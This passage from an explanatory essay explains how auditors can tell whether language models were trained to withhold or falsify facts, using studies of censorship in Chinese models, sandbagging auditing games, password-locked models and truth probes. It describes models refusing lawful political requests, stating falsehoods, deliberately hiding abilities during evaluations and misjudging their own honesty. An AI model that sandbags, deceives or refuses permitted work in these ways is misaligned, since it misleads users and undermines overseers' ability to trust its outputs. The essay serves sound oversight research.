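- **Avoidance.** Asked about internet censorship in China, a model left out the Great Firewall and said the government managed the internet "in accordance with the law". A developer could have trained this answer in, but a model could also learn it from official articles.
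- **Fabrication.** Asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a model called him a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. It is hard to see why any censor would choose this answer, and it looks like a guess by a model that had read almost nothing about Liu.

Pan and Xu acknowledge that inaccurate answers can come from sparse knowledge as well as from filtering. Resampling could help separate the two. If a model describes Liu as a scientist in one conversation, a general in the next and a poet in a third, those answers are almost certainly guesses. Pan and Xu have published their data, so another researcher could check how much the answers to each question varied. However, the developer may have created even a clear knowledge gap on purpose.

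Pan and Xu argue that training data alone can't explain the difference between Chinese and American models. They asked their questions in both Chinese and English. If censorship of the Chinese internet were the cause, they reason, the difference should mostly disappear in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

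They looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the law against domestic violence. Chinese and American models differed much less on these. If Chinese models were simply weaker, or more cautious about politics in general, they should have done worse on these too.

The control questions have a flaw, however. Pan and Xu chose less sensitive subjects by judgment, then checked that information about each was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. A model that had merely learned from the Chinese internet would therefore also do well on these questions and badly on the rest. The controls are evidence against technical weakness and general caution as explanations, but only the English questions are evidence against missing data. Even that evidence is limited, because a model trained largely on Chinese text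 may have the same gaps when it answers in English.

Pan and Xu present their study as observational and don't claim that regulation caused the censorship. They reached the models through the developers' APIs, so readers can't tell from their figures whether a refusal came from the weights or from a filter. They also held the wording of each question constant, and they note that calling Ai Weiwei an artist instead of a pro-democracy activist might have changed the answers.

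CAISI, a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, has measured something closer to false statements. It asks models questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has known talking points and counts how many of those points their answers agree with. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

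The difference between languages was larger for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that its answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores come from an expanded set of questions, so they can't be compared with the earlier DeepSeek scores. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China in AI, and the Commerce Secretary announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The academic studies are therefore a useful check, and their results are broadly consistent with CAISI's.

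### State media in the training data

One would expect a gap like Kimi's if Moonshot had trained the model to give Chinese readers the official line. But Kimi's training data may simply have contained more state media in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested whether training on such text could produce a gap by itself.

They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, but close to the overall rate for football and the weather.

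They then took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three collections:

- news articles that followed a government script
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
- a random sample of Chinese web text, without the documents in the other two collections.

Every version then went through the same standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two collections had a weaker effect in the same direction. Waight and colleagues also asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The original model and one trained on 64,000 documents of general web text answered that it was, but one trained on 64,000 documents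 of scripted news described China as a democratic country. The training also affected answers in English, but its effect was strongest in Chinese.

So a model can learn the official line, and repeat it more consistently in Chinese, without any developer training it to deceive. The scripted articles play the same role as the press release and its newspaper reprints in the dam example.

American models have language gaps as well. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into the same language, and gave unlabelled pairs to nine research assistants. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance. When another model judged the pairs, it chose the answer to the Chinese-language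 question in 84.0% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This result is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues don't know how closely their Llama experiment resembles commercial training. A favourable answer also isn't necessarily false. But the experiment shows that the mechanism works, and the resulting pattern appears in American models, whose developers had no evident wish to flatter Beijing.

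Messing, a co-author, repeated the main tests on newer models in 2026. Every model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. But DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly pro-China in both languages and ranked first of nine models in each. An auditor who looked only for a wide gap between languages might therefore worry more about Claude than about DeepSeek.

State media in the training data could well explain why a model in Pan and Xu's study answered that the government manages the internet according to law. It doesn't explain refusals well, since newspaper articles don't contain an assistant apologising that it can't help. The refusals most likely come from post-training or a filter. An innocent explanation is therefore easier to find for false answers, even though they are more troubling than refusals.

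### Why control topics are stronger evidence

Changing the language also changes the amount of training text, its slant and the reach of any filter, so the auditor can't tell which of them changed the answer. A better test keeps the language the same and changes only the topic, using control topics that resemble the suspect one in every respect except the suspected motive.

Suppose the investor that built the Velmora dam also built four others that failed. The auditor asks the model for the death tolls of all five disasters, and of twenty disasters of similar size, date and press coverage at other companies' dams. The model gets 17 of the 20 right but understates the death tolls at all five of the investor's dams. Poor knowledge of dams, or reluctance to discuss deaths, should have affected its answers about both groups.

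The model may still have copied the false figures innocently, because the investor may be better than its competitors at getting low figures into the newspapers. This matters because Waight and colleagues' control questions gave exactly the results they should have, and the cause could still be training text that no developer had chosen. The auditor should therefore include disasters about which other builders also spread false figures. If the model gives the true toll for those but not for the investor's dams, copying becomes a less likely explanation.

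### Changing only the country

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, came close to this ideal. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition or criticising a policy. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, that were identical except for the city names and the word for the government.

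Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of the fictional ones. Four American models refused 22.9%, 0% and 0.3%, respectively. Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it referred the user to official channels. The political activity was the same in each setting, so a general reluctance to discuss politics can't explain the difference.

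Liu and colleagues also tried a cruder comparison, which shows how much the careful matching matters. They found that the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But when they reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models in every possible way, about 24% of the arrangements gave a difference at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini removed the difference. Any comparison between small groups of models, including Pan and Xu's, depends partly on which models are included.

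Refusal rates varied with the kind of activity as well as the country. Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests that expressed an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, their refusal rate rose from 23.6% for opinions to 53.7% for organising. Earlier research found a similar pattern among Chinese censors, who care more about collective action than about criticism. General caution is unlikely to explain why a model would refuse to help with a lawful petition in favour of the government.

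Misunderstanding also cannot explain why the Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify requests instead of carrying them out, the three that answered every time correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising in 95.2% of cases.

Liu and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't reveal who or what caused the refusals. American models are also more cautious with requests about China, and there is no evidence that their developers intended this. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a similar result from the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta. Ten commercial models, nearly all American, refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning countries with restrictive speech laws and 14%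 of those concerning freer countries. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, and one refusal included the explanation that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China.

A model could learn from ordinary news that criticising Xi is dangerous, and general training to avoid legal trouble would then lead it to refuse. Some sensitivity to the country can therefore arise without a political motive. In Liu and colleagues' test, the country raised refusals by about 62 points in the Chinese models and 23 in the American ones. The difference of about 39 points needs a further explanation, such as deliberate training, a filter, or different training data.

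When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of naming China shrank by about 42 points. The models also deflected more often, evading requests without openly refusing them in 23% of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counts only refusals will miss many of these deflections. Counting them as failures to help made the effect in Chinese larger, but it was still smaller than in English.

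This may be partly because steering spreads to the control questions. CEIAS found that Chinese models often recited official positions when asked about human rights or political opposition in other countries, whatever those countries' relations with China. On the ten most affected topics, they did so in 24% of English answers and 59% of Mandarin answers. If a model treats foreign protests like Chinese ones, swapping the country makes little difference, and an auditor will underestimate the steering. Controls should therefore also include subjects far from politics, such as food and geography, on which the models CEIAS tested usually answered normally.

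CEIAS asked each model each question only once per language and used Claude to score the answers. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own system prompts. Its figures describe what OpenRouter users might see, which may differ from what the models would do on their own.

### Giving the model the facts

Refusing to help with a petition is different from stating a falsehood. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models will write social media posts that spread state propaganda, but it also includes two sets of control claims that come closer to factual questions. One contains 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France's hosting of the 2024 Olympics. The other contains 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests.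 The researchers asked for each post in four different ways, and an automated judge checked whether the result kept the claim intact.

The table shows the percentage of requests for which selected models wrote such a post. The last column shows the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Uncontroversial claims | China-critical claims | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 18 | 78 |
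| Kimi K3 | 88 | 24 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 41 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 77 | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99 | 92 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97 | 97 | 0 |

Unlike a question, the request in this design contains the fact, so the model doesn't need to know anything about Tiananmen to write the post. A knowledge gap therefore can't explain a failure. A copied falsehood is still a possible explanation, since a model that has learned the official version might reject the claim as untrue.

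However, the two sets of claims are not closely matched, because the Olympics and Tiananmen differ in how controversial they are as well as in the country concerned. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop of 18 points suggests that controversy has some effect of its own. If it affects DeepSeek V4 Flash equally, about 60 points of that model's drop remain unexplained. Equally damning and well-documented claims about other governments would have been a better control, because they would have shown directly whether the drop was specific to criticism of China.

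GLM 5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, yet its drop was smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This doesn't show that Z.ai leaves political answers alone, because Quelle and colleagues tested only in English. In the CEIAS experiment, an earlier model, GLM-5, inserted official positions into 8% of its English answers on the most affected topics but 62% of its Mandarin ones. Auditors who use control topics therefore still need to test in other languages, and to compare suspect and control topics within each language.

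None of these comparisons can reliably distinguish a trained model from a filtered one. Quelle and colleagues could partly do so for Kimi K3 because Moonshot's interface returned an error code for 55 of the 200 China-critical requests, which means the company's filter had blocked them. The remaining failures could have come from the weights or from a filter that returns no error code.

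## Drawing out withheld knowledge by prompting and fine-tuning

A model that answers 12 may also have 340 stored in its weights, and comparing its answers will often not bring the second figure out. An auditor can look for it more directly by changing the prompt or the model and asking again. The reasoning behind this kind of elicitation runs as follows:

1. The model gives a false answer to a question about some fact.
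2. The auditor changes the prompt or the weights, and the model then states the fact correctly.
3. Nothing in the change contained the fact, or anything from which the model could work it out.
4. The fact is too specific for the model to have hit on it by luck.
5. The model therefore already held the fact, and its false answer did not come from a knowledge gap.

Most mistakes happen at steps 3 and 4. An auditor who fine-tunes a model on a document that mentions 340 learns nothing when the model then answers 340. An auditor who tries two hundred prompts and stops at the first one that produces the figure also learns nothing, because a model that guesses often enough will eventually produce it.

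Drawing out a true fact shows that the model holds it, but not that anyone trained the model to withhold it. The model may have read both the true figure and a false one, and repeated the false one because it was more common. If auditors can't draw out the fact, the model may never have learned it, the technique may be too weak, or the developer may have implanted a false belief so thoroughly that the model no longer holds the true one.

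Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built an experiment that satisfies step 3. They tested whether unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose certain knowledge, removes the knowledge or only hides it. They applied unlearning to a set of facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Since the retraining facts don't reveal the others, any accuracy above chance must come from knowledge the model kept through unlearning.

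One of the unlearning methods trains the model on wrong answers, which closely resembles training in a falsehood. It lowered accuracy less than the other methods did. Whichever method was used, retraining restored accuracy on facts learned in pretraining to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining.

Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned the facts, which were random birth years for invented people. Its accuracy never rose above 31.2%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. When they taught a model those birth years by fine-tuning and then trained it on wrong ones, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, hardly better than the model that had never learned them. They suspect that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes, which are easy to reverse. A failed recovery is therefore weak evidence of ignorance,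 particularly for facts that a model learned late.

### Ninety questions on censored topics

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to models that companies had released. Researchers usually test elicitation on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw, but these flaws may not resemble any that commercial training produces. Chinese open-weight models offered a more natural case. They often refuse or state falsehoods on sensitive subjects, yet sometimes answer the same question correctly.

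The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward, Hong Kong and Liu Xiaobo. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The researchers kept the 100 questions that Qwen answered least accurately, making sure every topic was represented. They used 10 to tune their techniques and the other 90 to test them.

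To build a list of facts to look for, they sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an American model of similar ability, and split them into single claims. They kept a claim if it appeared at least three times and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. The final list had more than 1,500 facts. One was that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996.

For each technique, the model under test answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash checked whether each answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. A fact counted as recovered if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted it.

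### Which techniques brought the facts out

Some techniques change only the input. The auditor can ask for complete honesty in the system prompt, or write the opening words of the answer for the model to continue. The auditor can also drop the chat format, so that the model continues a document as a base model would, or fill the conversation with earlier questions and truthful answers. Techniques that change the model's internal workings include removing the direction in its activations that governs refusals, steering its activations towards truthfulness, and fine-tuning it for honesty.

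Honesty fine-tuning uses examples unrelated to the censored topics. In one dataset, a system prompt tells the assistant to play a mechanic who talks customers out of brake repairs. A customer describes a grinding noise, the assistant says it is harmless, and the customer asks whether that answer was honest. Training covers only the assistant's reply to this second question, in which it admits the deception. The dataset that worked best mixed honest and deceptive first answers, so the correct reply was not always a confession. Qwen3-32B wrote the replies in that dataset, so they could not have passed on facts about Tiananmen from an American model.

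The table shows the percentage of reference facts that Casademunt and colleagues recovered from each model. GPT-4.1-mini, which had supplied the facts, scored 97.8%.

| Model | Ordinary chat | Continuing a document | Truthful examples in the prompt | Honesty fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8 | 85.1 | 85.9 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 | Not tried |
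| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 87.4 | Not tried |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 67.2 | Not tried |

Honesty fine-tuning worked best on the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Its score rose from 26.5% to 73.2%, so the model contained nearly two thirds of the facts missing from its ordinary answers. The same training added less than nine points in Qwen3-32B, where several other techniques did better. Asking for honesty in the system prompt added about seven points in Qwen3-32B and almost nothing in the smaller model.

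The three largest models were too big for the researchers to fine-tune, but the two prompting techniques alone recovered most of the facts. When the conversation already contained 16 truthful answers, DeepSeek R1 often wrote in its reasoning that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, and then answered the sensitive one.

No technique removed all the false statements. After honesty fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking still contradicted 20.2% of the facts more often than it stated them, down from 43.8%. An auditor who tried one technique on one question could easily miss a fact that the model holds.

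### What the recovered facts establish

The study satisfies step 3 well, because material about brake repairs or trivia can't teach a model when Li Hongzhi left China. Some questions give away part of the answer, such as one that mentions that police detained Liu Xiaobo in late 2008, but the model saw the same questions in ordinary chat.

Step 4 is less certain. Some reference facts are vague enough to guess, such as the fact that videos of a clash in the Hong Kong metro circulated widely on social media. Continuing a document also produced much longer texts, which have more chances to mention any given fact. Lucky guesses could have raised the totals, but they can't plausibly account for increases of 40 or 60 points.

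The researchers selected the 100 questions with the worst answers, so the figures for ordinary chat don't show how often these models state falsehoods about China in general. The grading gave refusals 50 points out of 100 and false answers close to zero, so the selection favoured questions that drew falsehoods, whatever the cause. A question could score badly because the developer had suppressed the answer, because the model had never learned it, or because the five sampled answers happened to be poor. Bad luck can't explain the later improvement, though, since the researchers measured ordinary performance on fresh answers.

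The reference facts are claims that GPT-4.1-mini generated and Gemini accepted. This hardly matters for the year someone emigrated, but it matters more for a judgment such as whether the lack of an open investigation deepened public distrust, where a model could give a different answer without being wrong about any event.

Training on Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions and answers unrelated to honesty, also made the models more truthful. When Casademunt and colleagues replaced its answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3.2, the benefit disappeared. In Qwen3-32B, a conversation full of random chat also made later answers more honest, and they conclude that this accounts for most of the effect of giving truthful examples.

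These results weaken the idea that the models had been lying and that the training made them honest, but not the case that they already held the facts, since random chat doesn't teach a model about Liu Xiaobo either. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original Alpaca answers may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values. If so, the models had learned two accounts of the same events, and the training changed which one they gave. The document that the model was given to continue encouraged the same change, because it described one reply as censored and left the model to write an unbiased one.

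A model could have learned the official account from the scripted news that Waight and colleagues studied, even if its developer never tried to hide the other account. Recovering the facts from a model therefore rules out a knowledge gap, but the model may still have copied the falsehood from its training data. Refusals are better evidence of deliberate training, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused outright in 17.6% of its ordinary answers.

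Other researchers used the same 90 questions to test whether the truth of the fine-tuning data matters. They had Qwen 2.5 32B read 400 blog posts and argue for each author's gender, which it got wrong 29% of the time. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on arguments that reached the right answer and another on arguments that reached the wrong one. They also fine-tuned a second pair of copies on identical arguments, changing only the final answer.

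All four copies scored about 14 points lower than the original model on a measure of how far their answers adopted the Chinese government's framing. The drop was the same for true and false labels, so the further training itself caused it. The researchers later trained the model only on persuasive wrong arguments, selecting cases in which its activations usually still indicated the right answer. This made the model adopt the government's framing only slightly more.

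If a model answers better after honesty fine-tuning, an auditor therefore can't assume that the honesty in the data caused the improvement. Training a second copy of the model for just as long on irrelevant data would show how much of the improvement to discount. In tests by Casademunt and colleagues, honesty data still worked better than general chat.

### Asking the model to judge its own answers

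Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether censored models can recognise their own false answers. They showed each model its earlier answers, attributed them to another model, and asked whether they were accurate. Balanced accuracy was 86.3% for Qwen3-32B and 83.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. GPT-4.1-mini, judging the same answers, reached 91.8% and 96.3% respectively. Probes did almost as well as self-judgment for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking but clearly worse for Qwen3-32B.

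Asking for a confession in the same conversation worked less well. Qwen3-32B reached 75.3%, but Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reached only 34.4%, well below chance, so an auditor who relied on its confessions would usually draw the wrong conclusion. That model admitted to inaccuracy or bias after 51.6% of its truthful answers and 20.5% of its untruthful ones.

A model that answers 12 and then marks 12 as wrong when it appears under another name seems to have known better, but the figures above don't show that self-judgment can identify trained falsehoods. They measure how well the models separated truthful answers from untruthful ones, whereas an auditor has to separate trained falsehoods from honest errors, both of which are false. A detector that flagged every false answer would score 100% in the researchers' test but 50% in an auditor's test split evenly between trained falsehoods and honest errors.

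The way the researchers labelled answers also made the task easier. They left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed. They could also label an evasive answer untruthful even if it contradicted no fact, and a judge might recognise such an answer by its official tone without knowing anything about the event.

A model may well reject its own honest errors too, because recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compared direct questions with reversed ones. For example, a model might be able to say where the band Oasis played its first concert, but not which band played its first concert at that club. Models were worse at answering reversed questions, but did as well on them as on direct ones when they could choose from a list. To make self-judgment useful, an auditor would have to measure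 how often the model rejects its mistakes on subjects where nobody had a motive to deceive.

### Innocent models also hold more than they state

Calderon and colleagues measured how often ordinary models fail to state facts they hold. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the article up to the point where the fact appeared. It counted as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two of them reversed.

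GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning first recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly. *Inside-Out* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from models' internal activity. Scores computed from that activity in three models picked out correct answers better than anything the models expressed, by an average relative margin of 40%.

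Reasoning before an answer adds no outside information, so these recoveries pass step 3 just as honesty fine-tuning does. But the facts came from ordinary encyclopedia articles, and nobody had tried to hide them. A false answer followed by a true one can therefore be an innocent failure to recall a stored fact, which is neither a knowledge gap nor suppressed knowledge. Such failures are most common with obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues found that in the most capable models, storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25.

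Deliberately weakened models show how fine-tuning differs in its effects on models that withhold knowledge and models that lack it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Because the password reveals the model's real ability, researchers can measure how much of that ability an elicitation technique recovers without it.

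Training on a single good example often restored most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others as well, even when they had different passwords, but training on a subject that had never been locked had little effect. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that small models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards. A falsehood that a developer builds in early may likewise be harder to undo than one added later.

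In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added innocent models to this kind of test. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers. One sandbagger, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, while the other, Oak, did so only on hacking exercises. Two of the three innocent models had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the first had made the models.

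In the first phase, the investigators could prompt the models, read transcripts and use probes, but not train anything. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and recommended releasing only Cedar, which was not innocent. Prompting misled them most, because many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the scores of innocent models at least as much as Cedar's.

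Yew, one of the innocent models, was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators expected more from a model of its apparent size and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging. An auditor who assumes that a large model must know the Velmora toll could make the same mistake.

In the second phase the investigators could fine-tune the models, and they classified two out of five correctly. Training on one correct solution raised Cedar's scores sharply and exposed its concealment. They ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking exercises, but a later test showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Baobab, which was innocent, also gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and a Llama model that the investigators knew to be innocent gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. An auditor who treats any such gain as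 proof of concealment would wrongly flag both models.

The size of an improvement doesn't measure how much a model was withholding, because some of the gains came from learning something new. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe after training on one game. That game contained a winning sequence of moves, which kept working because the opponent always played the same way. Oak's gain on the hacking exercises was also far larger than the 13 points it had been hiding.

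Training on a different task was even less reliable. It raised Cedar's scores on most tasks, but a single coding example also raised the innocent Llama model's reasoning score by 10 points, as much as a reasoning example did. Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not raise its hacking score. A falsehood about one dam would resemble Oak's narrow sandbagging more than Cedar's. Honesty fine-tuning on unrelated data did work on the Chinese models, but their censorship covers many subjects, and the training addressed honesty directly.

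Taylor and colleagues studied skills rather than facts, with few models and one team of investigators, so their results don't give a false-positive rate for factual audits. A model can improve at a skill by seeing an example, but it can't learn the toll at one dam from the toll at another, so a well-designed test of facts would avoid some of these false positives, though not those caused by failures of recall. They conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it and advise developers to train it away. That would help a company that wants its model to tell the truth, but an auditor also has to find out why the model gave false answers.

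### Fine-tuning on matched topics

A better test gives suspect and innocent topics the same treatment and compares the gains. Take the investor whose five dams failed, and suppose that the auditor can download the model's weights. Deeb and Roger's method of training on some facts and testing on others can be adapted as follows:

1. **Collect the facts.** The auditor writes questions about specific, unrelated facts, such as death tolls, fines and the dates of ignored warnings. One group concerns the investor's dams and the other concerns comparable disasters at other builders' dams. The groups should match in press coverage, language and the direction of the questions, since all of these affect recall.
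2. **Select the errors.** The auditor asks every question several times and keeps 80 from each group that the model gets wrong, using the same rule for both. Asking them again gives a fresh starting score, free of the bad luck that may have put a question on the list.
3. **Train two copies.** One copy of the model learns the correct answers to 40 randomly chosen questions about the investor's dams. The other learns the correct answers to 40 questions about the matched dams. The format and training settings are identical.
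4. **Test the remaining questions.** Each copy answers the 40 questions from its own group that it did not see in training.

The result is the difference between the two gains:

excess gain = (after − before on the suspect topic) − (after − before on the matched topic)

Suppose both copies start with 2 correct answers out of 40. After training, the first gets 26 right and the second gets 10. Their gains are 60 and 20 percentage points, so the excess is 40. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so an excess of 40 is very unlikely to be chance. The 20-point gain on the matched dams reflects failures of recall and the general effects of further training, which can both occur when nobody has hidden anything.

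Only exact answers should count. If every correction in the training data raises a death toll, the model may learn to give bigger numbers, and an answer of 300 would then look like partial knowledge of 340. The matched group should therefore also contain understated figures. Some of these should be figures that other builders spread, which again helps to rule out copying.

Fine-tuning two more copies of the model would make the result easier to interpret. One is trained for just as long on irrelevant material, which shows how much any fine-tuning changes the answers. The other is trained on half of a set of invented dams with random death tolls, then asked about the other half. If it gets more of those right than it would by guessing, the questions themselves reveal the answers.

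An auditor who can't train the model could put corrected answers into the prompt instead. Casademunt and colleagues found that 16 examples worked better than 32 in Qwen3-32B. This method is weaker because a filter may still change the model's answers.

An excess gain would show that something makes the model withhold facts about the investor's dams in particular. That could still be an unintended side effect of, say, training the model to be careful about companies that sue their critics, so the matched builders should include some such companies. Zero excess gain is harder to interpret, because the errors may be honest or the developer may have implanted them as beliefs. The model may also hide each fact in a different part of its network, in which case, as Deeb and Roger warn, retraining on some facts might not bring out the others.

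## Reading truth from a model's internal activity

The tests so far all depend on what a model writes. Even after honesty fine-tuning, an auditor can count the figure 340 as recovered only if the model states it. An auditor who has the weights can instead check whether the model's activations while it processes a sentence about the dam resemble its activations for true sentences or for false ones.

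### Building a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of activations. In Llama-3.1-8B there are 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used this model and three others to study linear probes, which are the simplest and most common kind. An auditor could build one in four steps:

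1. Write several hundred statements whose truth is known, half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France") and half false.
2. Run each statement through the model and copy the activations at one layer for the final full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. Call this list h.
3. Use logistic regression to find a list of weights w, one for each activation, and a threshold term b, so that true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores.
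4. Score statements that played no part in the fitting.

The score is

w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where d is the number of activations. A positive score classifies the statement as true. The function 1/(1 + e^−score) turns the score into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a tiny model had only three activations, and fitting the probe gave weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −0.3. A statement with activations (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) would score 1.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 1.0, which converts to a probability of 0.73. A statement with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) would score −0.8, which converts to 0.31, so the probe would classify it as false.

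A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple sentences about cities, and from layer 4 onwards the probes separated true sentences of this kind from false ones almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes ranked negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. These early probes were probably detecting whether the city and country belong together rather than whether the sentence was true. An auditor who tested only sentences without negation would have missed this problem, which disappeared in the middle layers.

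Probes were also much less reliable when the model had to work something out, such as how many of five cities are in Germany. A death toll is a single stored fact, so it suits a probe better than the claim that Velmora was one of the three deadliest failures of its decade.

### What a probe should show for each cause

A truth probe is trained on true and false statements to estimate whether the model represents a given statement as true. The auditor can apply it to any sentence, including one the model would never write. A deception probe is trained on honest and dishonest behaviour to estimate whether the model is being dishonest as it writes its own reply.

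| Cause of the answer 12 | Truth probe on "340 people died" | Truth probe on "12 people died" | Deception probe on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error: knowledge gap | No clear result | No clear result | No flag |
| Honest error: copied falsehood | False | True | No flag |
| Suppressed knowledge | True | False | Flag, unless the false reply has become routine |
| Implanted belief | False | True | No flag |

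Only suppressed knowledge should stand out. An implanted belief looks just like a copied falsehood here too.

The last column's entry for suppressed knowledge is less certain than it looks. A deception probe learns from cases in which a model had a reason to deceive, such as an instruction or a role. A model fine-tuned on several hundred dialogues to answer 12 may give that answer without the internal activity that accompanied those lies. The truth probe could still show 340 as true, so an auditor should use both probes.

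Knowledge gaps cause trouble for a different reason. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out that a two-way probe has to call every statement true or false, even when the model has no information about it. They tested statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and found that common probes often classified them confidently. If a model had never read about Velmora, such a probe might well mark 340 as true by accident. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead train three probes, for true, false and neither, and combine the results. Across 16 models, they found a signal for "neither" that was distinct from the other two.

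They also object to the usual training labels. The statement that Bissau is in Congo is false, but a model that was never trained on text about Bissau has no information about where it is, so labelling the statement "false" trains the probe on geography rather than on what the model has learned. An auditor should therefore train the probe on facts that the model has demonstrably learned.

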